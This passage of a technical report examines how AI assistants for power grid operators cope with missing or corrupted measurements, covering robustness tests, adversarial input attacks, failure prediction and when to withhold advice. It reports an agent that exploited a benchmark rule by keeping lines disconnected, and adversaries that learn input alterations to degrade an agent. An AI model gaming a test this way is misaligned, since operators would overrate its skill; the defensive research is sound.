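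P₁₂ + P₁₃ = 1.2 + d/2

This exceeds the limit of 1.4 if d is greater than 0.4.

In the first branch, the assistant fills the gap with a forecast. If the forecast for d is 0.2, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 0.5, the flow after a failure would be 1.3, with a range from 1.25 to 1.45. An operator who is given only the best estimate will believe that the grid is secure. Reporting the range as well tells the operator that the grid is probably secure but would not be if the load at bus 2 were above 0.4. As a precaution, the assistant could also recommend moving 0.05 of production from bus 1 to a reserve unit at bus 3, which would lower the worst case to exactly 1.4. But the true load is 0.2, so this would mean starting a power station unnecessarily.

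In the second branch, the assistant asks the operator whether the load at bus 2 is above 0.4. The operator phones the substation. If the load is 0.2, nobody needs to do anything. If it is 0.45, the flow after a failure would be 1.425, and the assistant recommends starting the reserve unit.

Missing data at bus 2 would often matter less on a real grid than on this one. Most transmission lines have meters at both ends, so readings from neighbouring substations may be enough for the ordinary state estimator to reconstruct what happened there. The assistant would then have no reason to send the operator a request. A request becomes useful when several sources fail together, or when the one missing value determines whether the grid is within a limit.

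### Whether there is time to ask

Phoning a substation takes time, and a concept from the project's researchers can help to decide whether there is enough. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) define the "last time to decide" as the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline, which is the deadline minus the action's lead time. They don't apply this to requests for data, but it is simple to extend. The answer has to arrive early enough for the assistant to recalculate and the operator to decide before that moment.

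In the example, the deadline is 18:00. If the reserve unit takes 20 minutes to start, the operator must decide by 17:40. If someone at the substation reads out the load by 17:30, the operator has 10 minutes for the new study and the decision. But if the substation is unstaffed and a technician needs 40 minutes to get there, the reading will arrive at 18:00, 20 minutes too late.

The assistant can make this comparison before it asks, if it has a realistic estimate of how long an answer takes. It can also attach a default to the request, such as starting the reserve unit at 17:40 unless the operator has confirmed a load below 0.4 by then. The operator would still decide, and a late answer would no longer leave the grid exposed. The deadline also depends on the remedy, since an operator who could solve the problem by switching a line can wait longer for data than one who needs a power station.

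Requests for information take up the operator's attention as well as time. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues argue that whenever an AI system asks for information, the person it asks must be able to understand the purpose. The assistant could meet this standard by warning that the grid may not survive the loss of line 1–3 if the load at bus 2 exceeds 0.4, which would also let the operator know how precise the answer needs to be. Reporting only that data quality is insufficient would not meet it. On a large grid with dozens of missing values, the assistant would have to rank them by their effect on the decision and ask for only one or two.

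### Who decides that the data are too poor

The position paper does not assign this decision to anyone. It does cite human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's idea of "self-awareness", which means that an AI system should detect situations outside its operating limits and inform the user. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also want the system to quantify uncertainty in its models and data so that people know its limitations.

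An agent's own confidence is weak evidence that its data are good, because the agent calculates it from those same data. It is safer to check time stamps, observability and residuals before the agent receives its input. *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (2026), a paper on correcting grid simulators from field measurements, recommends similar data screening, synchronisation and filtering, along with a strategy for missing measurements. It adds that a learned model can do without some quantities if the remaining measurements carry enough information about the relevant behaviour.

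How much data is enough depends on the decision. If each line in the example could carry 1.6, the range from 1.25 to 1.45 would be harmless, and the assistant could advise without knowing the load at bus 2. With a limit of 1.4, the same gap matters because the top of the range exceeds the limit. A fixed rule, such as raising an inaccuracy alarm when 5% of readings are missing, would therefore interrupt operators over harmless gaps and fail to flag a single missing value that decides whether the grid is secure. A better test is whether any plausible value of the missing data would change the recommendation. This requires more calculation, and it fails if the range assumed to be plausible is too narrow. The grid company could set the ranges and the acceptable risk in advance for the software to apply. Operators should still be able to declare data unreliable, because they may know, for example,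 that a crew is working on the meters at that substation.

Asking for data also does not correct a faulty simulator. Even with perfect measurements, an agent may have learned from a model that behaves differently from the real grid. *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* proposes keeping the operator's existing simulator and training a second model on the difference between simulated and measured disturbances. The simulation and the measured event must have approximately the same initial flows, grid configuration and disturbance, so this method also needs good data. The position paper's description of AI4REALNET's use case covers only problems with data. An operator can supply a missing load value, but has no comparable way to correct a simulator's model of how a generator responds.

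### When the operator has no data either

The second branch assumes that the operator can find out something the assistant cannot. But operators get most of their information from the same SCADA system. When a remote terminal unit fails, the operator's screen has the same gap or outdated value as the assistant's input. The operator can help only by using another source, such as a call to the substation, a neighbouring control centre, a maintenance schedule, or the memory of a recent switching order. After a complete loss of monitoring, the operator would have to telephone for the data the assistant requested.

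The operator's answer may also be wrong, as MISO's first answer about Stuart–Atlanta was. An assistant should therefore record where an answer came from and when someone took the reading, and the state estimator should give it an error σ like any other measurement. In the example, the estimator still could not detect a mistake in the phoned value, because the only other measurement is the flow on line 1–3, which makes the phoned value a critical measurement. Asking for a second value during the same call would solve this. If the load is 0.2, the meter on line 1–2 should read 0.5, and any other reading would show that something is wrong before the operator acts on the phoned value.

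If the whole SCADA system fails, phone calls cannot replace it quickly. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues report that the project assessed its use cases with a European Commission checklist for trustworthy AI and concluded that these systems need fallback mechanisms, including clear notifications to operators and the ability to revert to manual control. That advice is sound when the assistant has failed but the EMS still works. When the EMS has failed too, the operator lacks the tools for manual control and has to follow the procedures that NERC suggests for lost tools. The assistant should then raise an inaccuracy alarm and stop recommending actions, but it might still use the last good estimate to work out which substations staff should visit first.

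Operators who rely on an assistant may also lose the skill to handle data problems without it. An assistant that handles minor gaps well for years could leave its operators less prepared for a major one. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues warn that people who only supervise a system quickly become less vigilant. Requests for data may counteract this a little, because they keep the operator involved in working out the grid's state.

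### What the project had built by late 2026

Most of the project's documented results are software and test methods. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official report for October 2024 to September 2025, lists new scenarios for Grid2Op, several kinds of agents, and methods for estimating how uncertain an agent is. One of these methods is conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to calculate a range that should contain the true value a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. It could supply the range for the load at bus 2. Its guarantee depends on new cases resembling past ones, so it may not hold when a substation fails, which may well happen on an unusual day.

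The researchers also wrote an evaluation protocol with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios across the three kinds of network. It covers reliability, adaptability and efficiency, and includes procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload. CORDIS does not list which indicators apply to missing data. Separately, Tjhay and colleagues tested an agent in Grid2Op on deliberately corrupted inputs, and other project members built a program that predicts when an agent will fail.

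Operators would use the assistant through InteractiveAI, a prototype interface that the project took over and is developing further. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe four panels: a live map of the grid, a timeline, a list of alerts (for example, overloads and contingency risks), and recommendations with indicators of their impact. An inaccuracy alarm would fit into the list of alerts, but it would need to stand out because it puts the other alerts in doubt.

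In 2026 the project combined its grid software in an open-source release called AINETUS. LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's organisation for energy software, hosts it. The package includes InteractiveAI, Grid2Op, learning agents and a fast neural network for calculating power flows. It also includes what Bessa calls alarm functions, which are failure prediction, uncertainty modelling and a dashboard for explanations. AI4REALNET keeps its wider code in 40 repositories.

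AINETUS is still at an early stage. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page places it in the "Sandbox", the foundation's entry level. The project currently focuses on switching and changes in generation to relieve congestion, and the page lists smart alarm management as future work. According to Bessa's presentation, the partners had developed and tested the components within the project and planned to integrate them on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, with releases in March 2026, September 2026 and March 2027. None of the three sources, CORDIS, Bessa and LF Energy, reports a trial in which an operator supplied missing data or the assistant ran on live measurements.

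The simulator limits what the existing tests can show about real operation. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks built on Grid2Op, notes that the environment relies on realistic but synthetic data, and that a system like RTE's may have hundreds to thousands of buses. It calls for larger grids, real or more realistic data, and tests of whether the grid could withstand the failure of any single component. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that even GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to reach a control room, still needs ways to quantify its uncertainty, robustness and reliability.

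Before it ends in March 2027, the project could test the second branch in simulation. Researchers could hide one substation's readings in Grid2Op and have operators answer the assistant's requests after realistic delays, and sometimes incorrectly. They could count how many answers arrived before the decision deadline and how many changed the recommendation. Running the same cases with forecasts instead of the operators' answers would show whether asking was worth the interruption.

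## Tests of grid agents on missing and wrong measurements

AI4REALNET aims for an assistant that can cope with noisy and partly missing data. Tjhay and colleagues measured how well an existing agent does this by feeding it corrupted readings. They also sought a method for assessing robustness, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't say in detail how to assess this. A related study from 2026 examines a controller with few sensors and an inaccurate model of its grid, and another from the same year corrects uncertain load data before the agent receives them.

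### Corrupting what the agent reads

The 2025 experiment ran 35 episodes on a 14-bus grid simulated in Grid2Op. Each episode lasted up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. A separate program, the perturbation agent, altered readings on their way from the grid to the grid agent. It did not change the actual flows, so a wrong reading could cause damage only through the grid agent's response.

The agent tested was the CurriculumAgent, an open-source program. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) developed it from a runner-up in a 2020 competition and described it in *Managing power grids through topology actions*. Its training has four stages. A "Teacher" waits until a line exceeds 92.5% of its limit, simulates every available switching action and records the best one. The actions it picks most often form a short list, which in the original entry had 208 actions out of nearly 67,000. A rule-based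 "Tutor" then uses the list to collect examples of grid states with a good action for each. A neural network, the "Junior", learns to imitate these examples, and the "Senior" starts from that network and improves it by reinforcement learning. The original entry's training included forced line outages, so the agent's design accounts for lost lines, which are a different problem from lost readings.

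To imitate natural faults, the perturbation agent works through a simple procedure at each step:

1. With a set probability, such as 20%, it makes one more reading faulty.
2. With probability 0.2 the faulty reading becomes zero. Otherwise the program multiplies it by a factor, so that it comes out too high or too low.
3. The fault lasts six steps on average, or half an hour, and then the true reading returns.

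The "20%" could easily suggest that a fifth of all readings are wrong, but far fewer are. The average number of faulty readings at any moment is the number of new faults per step times their average duration:

0.2 × 6 = 1.2 at the 20% setting

1.0 × 6 = 6 at the 100% setting

At 20%, the agent receives entirely clean data in roughly three steps out of ten. A new zero appears with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per step, or about once every two hours.

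Tjhay and colleagues assess robustness by how stable the agent's choices are and how much reward it loses under corrupted inputs, and resilience by how it recovers after its performance has dropped. They also report survival, which in Grid2Op means how much of an episode the grid gets through before it fails.

At the 20% setting, survival was about 95%, and the faults changed the agent's action 6.1 times per 1,000 steps. At the 100% setting, where new faults are five times as frequent, this rose to 33.7 times. At both settings, about three actions changed for every hundred faults. Most faults did not change the action, presumably because the grid was quiet or the reading had little to do with the decision.

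For an assistant that advises a human, the number of changed actions is more informative than survival. A day has 288 steps, so 6.1 changed actions per 1,000 steps is nearly two a day, and 33.7 is nearly ten. Many of them may be harmless, since several actions can relieve the same overload and a simulated grid often survives a poor choice. But an operator would have to consider each one as a recommendation, and might stop reading the good ones after a few bad ones, which a survival figure of 95% does not reflect.

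The effects of a wrong action can also outlast the bad reading that caused it. On the grid that Lehna and colleagues used, an agent that has disconnected a line must wait three steps before it can act on that line again. The reading may recover during the wait while the line stays disconnected. Tjhay and colleagues measure recovery separately, which captures some of this lasting effect.

### A zero that looks like a reading

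Software often replaces a lost value with zero, which is hazardous here because zero is also a legitimate reading. A line may carry no power because it is open or because its two ends happen to be in balance. An agent that receives a zero cannot tell from the number alone whether the sensor has failed.

Such a zero matters most where an agent has an activation threshold, below which it does nothing. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed agents built for Grid2Op and found that many act only when the most heavily loaded line exceeds a set share of its limit. This share ranges from 60% to 100%, with an average of 93%.

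In the three-bus grid, every line can carry 1.4. If the true flows are 0.75, 0.6 and 1.35, line 1–3 is at 96% of its limit, and an agent with a threshold of 95% would start looking for a remedy. But if the reading on line 1–3 turns into zero, the highest loading the agent receives is 54%, and it does nothing. A fault can also make the agent act unnecessarily. With true flows of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the highest loading is 57%. If a fault multiplies the reading on line 1–3 by 1.7, it becomes 1.36, or 97% of the limit, and the agent starts looking for a remedy that the grid does not need.

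An ordinary state estimator would detect both errors, because the three flows no longer add up. With σ = 0.05, the chi-square total for the false zero is 243, against a limit of 6.6. Grid2Op has no estimator, so the test is harsher than reality in exposing the agent to faults that a control room would often remove first. But it is also milder in that its faults start one at a time, whereas a failed remote terminal unit takes out all of a substation's readings together.

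Designers can easily remedy the false zero by giving the agent a second input for each reading, showing whether that reading is valid. SCADA systems already carry such quality flags. The agent would need to be trained with missing readings to learn what the flags mean.

It would also need a useful way to act on them. Tjhay and colleagues describe no option to abstain, only the usual action of doing nothing, so their scores measure how well the agent performs when it has to decide on bad data every time. An agent that recognised a corrupted input could not have earned credit for reporting it. Setting the threshold for abstaining is a separate problem, but any test of abstention would also need to count at least how often the agent withheld wrong advice and how often it withheld correct advice.

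### Inputs altered to do harm

Random faults mostly hit readings that do not matter at the time, so Tjhay and colleagues also tested the agent against adversarial programs, which choose their alterations to make it perform badly. One of these programs learns by trial and error which alterations work. Against it, all three of the study's headline measures fell below 30%, even though the grid and the agent were unchanged.

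The survival rate of about 95% applies to ordinary sensor faults at a moderate rate. The result under the adversary is closer to a worst case, and a real attacker would need access to the data on their way to the agent and considerable knowledge of how it reacts. A grid company would want both numbers. Passing the random test is not enough to call an agent robust, but an agent that fails under a tailor-made attack in simulation may still be suitable for everyday use.

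The missing state estimator also matters here, because a residual test would leave the attacker much less freedom. Running the same adversary behind an estimator would show how much damage it could still do and how many of its attacks an inaccuracy alarm could report.

One defence is to train the agent against an adversary. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies this to the devices that regulate voltage on local networks, where falsified measurements can lead the controller to wrong settings. Such training may make an agent perform worse in normal operation. Van der Sar and colleagues trained one set of agents on an undisturbed 14-bus grid and another on the same grid with an opponent that disconnects lines. On the undisturbed grid, the first set completed 78.6% of episodes and the second only 35.4%. With the opponent present, neither set completed any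 episodes, though the agents trained against it survived 5.7% of the steps, compared with 4.7% for the others. However, the opponent attacked lines rather than measurements, and some training settings also differed between the sets.

### Few sensors and an inaccurate grid model

Most connection points in local low-voltage networks have no live measurement, so data are always sparse. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) built a controller for such a network and tested it with noisy readings and a faulty grid model. The network layout is a real one from Schleswig-Holstein Netz, a German grid company, but the loads are synthetic and represent a future with many more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps. The researchers simulated one year in 15-minute steps, which gave 35,040 situations, and used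 a fifth of these for testing.

The controller receives measurements from 10% of the buses and can reduce production or consumption at those buses. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, first decides whether the readings indicate a violation, meaning a voltage outside its allowed range or an overloaded line. If they do, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets how much power to cut at each of these buses, then corrects the amounts over several further steps using new readings. Otherwise, the controller takes no action.

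The controller can protect buses it does not measure because, during training, the simulator calculated the reward from the full grid state. The network could therefore learn what a given pattern at the measured buses usually implies for the others. The controller never calculates the missing voltages, but it has learned to act as though it had a rough estimate of them.

For the noise test, the researchers added random errors to the readings, with a standard deviation of half the manufacturer's stated uncertainty range. For the model test, they changed the resistance, reactance and capacitance of every line by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5%. They then trained a controller on the altered grid and tested it on the original, to simulate a company whose records of its lines are slightly wrong.

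| Condition | Reduction in total violation | Violations missed by the first stage | False alarms by the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact readings and model | 98.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Half the stated noise | 98.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Full noise | 98.8% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Inaccurate grid model | 79.6% | 9.2% | 0.1% |

Noise had little effect, but with errors of a few percent in the cable data, the controller failed to remove about a fifth of the total violation. The number of test cases that still had a violation after the controller acted rose from 60 to 301.

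A likely reason is that noise changes from reading to reading. It makes the controller cut too much power in one case and too little in the next, and repeated corrections cancel part of the error. The controller also cuts more power than an ideal calculation with full data would, though less than twice as much, which leaves some margin. An error in the model shifts the controller's actions in the same direction every time. Hoppe and colleagues infer that their altered grid tended to have higher minimum voltages than the real one, so the controller learned to cut too little. A different set of random changes might have made it cut too much, which would have left customers with less power but resulted in fewer violations.

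The first stage's errors are particularly relevant to an assistant. Noise caused missed violations and false alarms in similar proportions. With the wrong model, the first stage raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly one violation in ten. An operator can learn from a false alarm that something is wrong with the tool, but a missed violation looks the same as normal operation because the controller is silent in both cases. The first stage can answer "violation" or "no violation", but it cannot report that it has too few readings to decide.

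The study does not test what happens when a sensor fails. The same 10% of buses are measured throughout, so the controller always receives its full set of inputs. The test cases also come from the same simulated year as the training cases, which makes the learned link between measured and unmeasured buses look more reliable than it would be if customers' habits changed. Hoppe and colleagues list wrong switch positions and changing load profiles as topics for later work.

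### Estimating the loads before the agent acts

Another approach improves the agent's data without changing the agent. Data assimilation, which is also used in weather forecasting, combines a running forecast with new measurements to estimate the current state. Unlike ordinary least-squares state estimation, which fits readings from a single moment, it also uses information from earlier readings. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (Hu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate the loads on a grid before a controller sets the generators.

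The simulator uses the layout of a Grid2Op grid with 36 substations, 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators, and adds one large storage unit. It calculates flows with the DC model. The controller starts with a forecast for each load, but the true loads drift away from the forecasts by a common random factor. At each step, the controller receives a noisy reading of every load.

The filter represents its uncertainty by an ensemble, a set of 50 possible versions of the loads. For each load it works with the relative deviation from a nominal value, x = L/L_nom − 1, so a load of 120 megawatts with a nominal value of 100 has x = 0.2. One five-minute cycle goes as follows:

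1. **Predict.** The filter takes the 50 versions from the previous cycle and shifts each of them by the change in the forecast. It then adds a small random amount to each, with a standard deviation of 0.03, because the forecast may have drifted further.
2. **Read.** A measurement y = arctan(x) + noise arrives for every load. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The arctangent is an artificial choice that makes the problem non-linear.
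3. **Update.** The filter generates 50 new versions that agree with both the prediction and the reading.
4. **Pass on.** It averages the new versions, converts the result back to megawatts and gives it to the controller.

The third step is where this filter, the Ensemble Score Filter, differs from older ones. The "score" is the slope of the logarithm of a probability density, and it points from any value towards more probable ones. The filter starts from pure random noise and moves each sample in small steps along the sum of two slopes. One comes from the predicted ensemble. The other comes from the reading and equals

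(y − arctan(x)) / (σ²(1 + x²))

with σ = 0.1. This pulls x up when the reading is higher than x would imply, and down when it is lower. The weight of the second slope grows from zero at the start to one at the end. Image generators turn noise into pictures by a similar process, but they need a trained neural network to supply the slope. Here the filter computes it directly from the ensemble.

A simpler calculation shows roughly what these settings do. If all the uncertainties were Gaussian and the deviations small, each new reading would close about 26% of the gap between prediction and measurement. Suppose a load of 100 megawatts jumps to 120 while the forecast stays at 100, and the readings happen to be exact. The estimate would be about 105 megawatts after one reading, 109 after two and 112 after three. After 25 minutes it would still be 4 or 5 megawatts too low. The estimate responds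 slowly but is steadier than the readings, with a standard deviation of about 5 megawatts, compared with 10 for a single reading.

Hu and colleagues compared three kinds of load information under identical conditions: the forecast alone, the filtered estimate and the true loads. In 15 scenarios, they first used a fixed rule that matches generation to the estimated total load. Then they trained five agents on the true loads, froze the agents and tested them with each kind of information. Finally, they made the loads deviate 1.4 times as far from the forecasts as before and ran the frozen agents again.

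| Load information | Fixed rule: average steps survived | Trained agents: steps with a line above 80% | Larger deviations: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 1,337 | 57.6 | 45 of 50 |
| Filtered estimate | 2,261 | 44.7 | 48 of 50 |
| True loads | 2,540 | 34.5 | 49 of 50 |

Under the fixed rule, the filter reduced the typical error per load by about 20%, from 7.1 to 5.7 megawatts, and survival increased by 69%. This modest improvement had a large effect because the storage unit had to absorb every error, and a run could end when the storage was full or empty. The trained agents managed the storage deliberately and completed every run in the normal test, whichever information they had. The filter mainly helped them by reducing the time that lines spent near their limits. When deviations were larger, the filter also raised the agents' average reward by 11% and did better than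 the forecast in nine of ten scenarios.

Better data did not make up for a poor control rule. In a separate comparison, a fixed rule given the true loads lasted 2,106 steps on average. With an added simple instruction to keep the storage half full, it reached the 3,000-step maximum in every scenario. In some runs the rule lasted longer with filtered loads than with true ones, because its mistakes happened to leave the storage in a better position.

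The filter also erred in the same direction at many loads at once, as one would expect when all the loads drift together and the estimate lags behind them. If the 37 loads had independent errors of 5.7 megawatts each, the error in their total would be about 34 megawatts, but it was 119. An assistant that checked one load at a time would underestimate how far off the total might be.

Two features of the test made it easier for the agents. Only the load values in their input were uncertain, while line loadings and renewable production stayed exact, so the agents could still recognise a real overload. Each load also had a new reading at every step. Hu and colleagues did not test missing readings or compare their filter with the raw readings or a simpler filter. The results therefore support correcting a forecast with measurements, but they do not show that this particular filter is needed.

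### When filling a gap helps and when it hides it

The same filter could bridge a missing reading by skipping the update. It would then shift its last estimate along with the forecast, and the 50 versions would spread further apart at every step. Filling a gap this way can help or mislead an operator.

For example, a grid might be secure as long as one load stays below 115 megawatts. The load's nominal value and current estimate are both 100 megawatts, and its forecast is flat. With fresh readings, the Gaussian approximation gives a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, and the chance that the load exceeds 115 is about 1 in 600. After an hour without readings, the estimate is still 100, but the standard deviation has grown to almost 12 and the chance is about 1 in 10. The filter contains the information needed for a warning, but the controller in Hu and colleagues' study receives only the average,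 so it would treat the two situations alike.

An assistant can therefore estimate a missing reading and still tell the operator that it is missing, by reporting the spread of the estimate and the age of the last real reading. The assistant can also use the spread as the range of plausible values when it tests whether the missing reading could change its recommendation.

Filling in missing measurements works best when the quantity changes smoothly and the gap is short. *Real-time optimal control with shallow recurrent decoder networks* (2026), a paper from outside power engineering, describes a controller for a simulated fluid flow that replaces failed sensors' readings with forecasts. The forecasts had an average error of 0.19%, and control was almost as good with failure probabilities of up to 50% as with every sensor working. However, fluids obey fixed equations, and the forecaster had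 learned from the same kind of flow. If a sensor fails independently at each step with probability 50%, gaps also last only two steps on average. On a grid, customers' electricity use on a stormy evening is less predictable, and a broken communication link may take hours to repair.

The method's main weakness appears during storms. Forecasts and learned estimates are based on what usually happens, but sensors often fail because something unusual is happening. A line trip, for example, may also cut off communication with the line's substation. The filled value then describes the grid as it would have been without the trip, and it can pass the residual test, like the forecast load in the three-bus grid.

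The filter also needs a signal that a reading is missing. If a failed sensor delivers zero megawatts for a load of 100, x becomes −1 and the reading y would be about −0.79. Under the approximation above, the estimate would fall by about 20 megawatts in a single step and then keep falling. If the software instead sets y to zero, the filter treats the load as exactly at its nominal value, so the missing reading looks normal.

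Some researchers avoid the separate step of filling in missing measurements. *On the Potential of Digital Twins for Distribution System State Estimation* (2025) proposes a neural network that estimates voltages directly from incomplete measurements over recent time steps. The paper argues that errors accumulate when one program fills the gaps and another treats the result as data. Direct estimation may well give more accurate voltage estimates, but it removes the point at which an engineer could see which values were measured and which were filled in, so the estimator would have to report its own uncertainty.

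### From small simulated grids to real ones

The results of these experiments depend heavily on the set-up, including the grid and the faults tested. In tests by van der Sar and colleagues on a 14-bus grid, the same size as in the 2025 experiment, reducing the standard agent's input to the line loadings alone raised its share of completed episodes from 78.6% to 92.8%. A survival figure of 95% under random faults would probably change just as much with a different agent, threshold or set of scenarios.

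Larger grids have more measurements around each line, which gives an estimator more to check a bad reading against. But they also have more combinations of switch positions, and learned models can fail badly on combinations missing from their training data. *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested neural networks that predict power flows, some of them trained only on intact grids. After the loss of a single line, the mean squared error of one network rose from 0.051 to 1.467 on a 14-bus grid, and that of another rose from 0.113 to 7.897 on a 118-bus grid. When a tenth of the training cases included outages, the error on unseen outages of the smaller grid was between 0.07 and 0.12. The inputs in this test were correct, so an agent that uses such a network to check its own recommendations could be confidently wrong even with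 good data.

More recent work has moved to larger grids but has not addressed corrupted inputs. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to AI4REALNET's 2026 challenge on a 118-bus grid, which completed 189 of 208 test scenarios. The disturbances were line outages, and the paper describes no errors in the controller's readings. The controller tests candidate actions by simulating the next ten minutes from the current readings. A wrong reading would enter every simulation, so comparing more candidates would not reveal it.

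The same entry shows how a test can reward the wrong skill. In the challenge, the program that causes outages cancels an attack if one of its target lines in that region is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore kept selected lines disconnected to prevent attacks. They acknowledge that the benefit depends on the benchmark's rule. On a real grid, disconnecting one line would not stop a storm from damaging others. Tests with faulty readings can reward similar shortcuts. An agent trained on faults that always last about six steps might learn to wait half an hour whenever its inputs look odd, which would fail if a sensor stayed broken overnight.

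Standard tests on real data would help. AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol for power grids, railways and air traffic includes perturbation agents that imitate failures and cyberattacks, according to CORDIS. A second European project, GridData, began in June 2025. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026) explains that the project is designing a uniform way to test grid software, using quality-checked measurements from real grids supplemented by simulated data. The project's subjects include congestion forecasting. VSL, the Dutch metrology institute and a participant in the project, lists input data quality, robustness and uncertainty among the things to be tested, and considers a one-off check of the software insufficient for AI.

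For missing data, the most useful recordings would be of real measurement failures. A control room's archive records when readings stopped, which others stopped with them and how long they were missing. Replaying those gaps in a simulator would replace the six-step average with durations that operators have actually faced, and would remove all of a substation's readings as often as that happens in practice.

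## Predicting when an assistant will be wrong and withholding its advice

The agent that Tjhay and colleagues tested had to choose an action at every step, however poor its inputs were. An assistant that can abstain also needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and a rule for deciding when that risk is too high to give advice. AI4REALNET has a program that partly provides this estimate by predicting when a grid agent is about to fail. Bessa presents it as a highlight of the project's open-source software.

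### A program that predicts an agent's failure

In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) built the predictor from the failures of three agents on a simulated 118-bus grid. One agent never acts. Another, based on the CurriculumAgent, starts switching when a line reaches 95% of its limit. The third extends that agent and looks for a better overall arrangement of the grid's connections once a line reaches 85%. Each agent ran 1,662 one-week scenarios ten times, with different random disturbances. The passive agent failed in 99% of its runs and the other two in about 70%, for a total of nearly 40,000 failures.

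The predictor receives the type of agent in charge and a single observation of the grid. In this simulator an observation has 4,295 values, including flows, loads, generation, planned maintenance and how long each line has been overloaded. The predictor returns one of four labels: survival, or failure in one, three or five steps (5, 15 or 25 minutes). The examples of survival come from moments when a line was heavily loaded but any failure was at least six steps away, so the predictor could not simply learn that heavy loading means failure. Half of the 189,563 examples are survivals, and the three failure labels share the other half equally.

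Lehna and colleagues compared five models. The best was LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It chose the right label in 82% of test cases and correctly separated survival from failure in 87%. It also separated survival from failure correctly in 87% of 6,036 observations from separate scenarios that RTE supplied.

The model's warnings are weaker when they come earlier. One step before a failure, it gave the correct label an average probability of 81%, but five steps before, it still gave survival 38%. This is partly because a sudden line outage can bring down a grid that looked healthy 25 minutes earlier. Losing the line between substations 21 and 22 caused 4,057 of the failures. This outage always led to a collapse within three steps because the agents could not reduce the consumption that the line supplied.

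In those 4,057 cases, no recommendation would have saved the grid after that outage, so a failed run does not prove that the advice was wrong. An agent can also make poor choices for hours without causing a collapse. The program is therefore closest to a low-confidence alarm, which warns that the agent may not be able to solve the problem. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier competition, held in 2021, that rewarded agents for raising such alarms before a failure.

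Lehna and colleagues' predictor would be a poor inaccuracy alarm as it stands. They trained and tested it on complete, exact observations. Of the 30 inputs that most influence its predictions, 16 count how long a line has been overloaded. In a control room, software would have to calculate those counts from flow readings. A failed sensor that reports zero would reset the count for its line, and the predictor would probably become more optimistic.

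### What a stated probability is worth

The 87% accuracy comes from a test in which half of the cases were failures, so alarms would be much less reliable on a real grid, which hardly ever fails. Suppose that one in a hundred heavily loaded moments precedes a failure, and that the predictor is right 87% of the time whether or not a failure follows. In 10,000 heavily loaded moments, it would raise 87 correct alarms and 1,287 false ones, so only about one alarm in 16 would be real.

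The probabilities need the same correction. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that of all the cases in which it gives a 10% chance of failure, about 10% fail. One that is calibrated on a data set with equal numbers of failures and survivals will overstate the danger wherever failures are rare. If nothing else differs between the two settings, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

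true odds = stated odds × (failures per survival in real use)

A stated probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With one failure for every 99 survivals, the true odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The averages of 38% and 81% above don't show whether the predictor is calibrated, because they group cases by outcome, and checking calibration requires grouping them by predicted probability.

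An assistant's stated confidence can also be accurate overall but much too high when data are degraded. For example, an assistant might make 1,000 recommendations, each with a stated confidence of 95%. Of the 900 made with complete data, 882 are right. Of the 100 made with some sensors missing, 68 are right. In total, 950 are right, which matches the stated 95%, but an operator who had learned to trust that figure would be misled when sensors were missing.

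### When silence costs less than a mistake

Once the assistant has a usable probability of error, the decision to abstain comes down to costs. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, C the cost of wrong advice and W the cost of withholding advice. Assume that correct advice costs nothing and that the operator follows it. Advising then has an expected cost of pC, and withholding costs W. The assistant should withhold its advice when

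pC > W, that is, when p > W/C

With W = 1 and C = 20, the threshold is 5%. If losing telemetry from a substation raises p from 2% to 8%, the expected harm from advising rises from 0.4 to 1.6. This exceeds W, so the assistant should withhold its advice. If the operator has only minutes to act and would struggle to find a remedy alone, W might be 5. The threshold is then 25%, and advice with an 8% chance of error is much better than none.

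The assistant can also advise with a warning. If the warning takes operator time valued at k and leads the operator to catch a share q of the wrong recommendations, the expected cost is k + p(1 − q)C. The table uses k = 0.3 and q = 0.5.

| Probability of error | Advise | Advise with a warning | Withhold, W = 1 | Withhold, W = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 8% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1 | 5 |

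At 2%, the warning is not worth the operator's time. At 8%, it is the best choice if W is 5 and nearly as good as withholding the advice if W is 1. Even then, the warning is worthwhile only if the operator catches at least about a fifth of the errors, and an operator in a hurry may well catch fewer.

Abstaining more often lowers the error rate of the advice that remains, but the operator gets less advice. We use "advice rate" for the share of cases in which a system answers. Researchers call this coverage, but that word has another meaning in conformal prediction. For example, an assistant might face 1,000 situations: 800 with complete data and a 2% chance of error, 150 after a loss of telemetry with an 8% chance, and 50 with data so poor that the chance is 40%.

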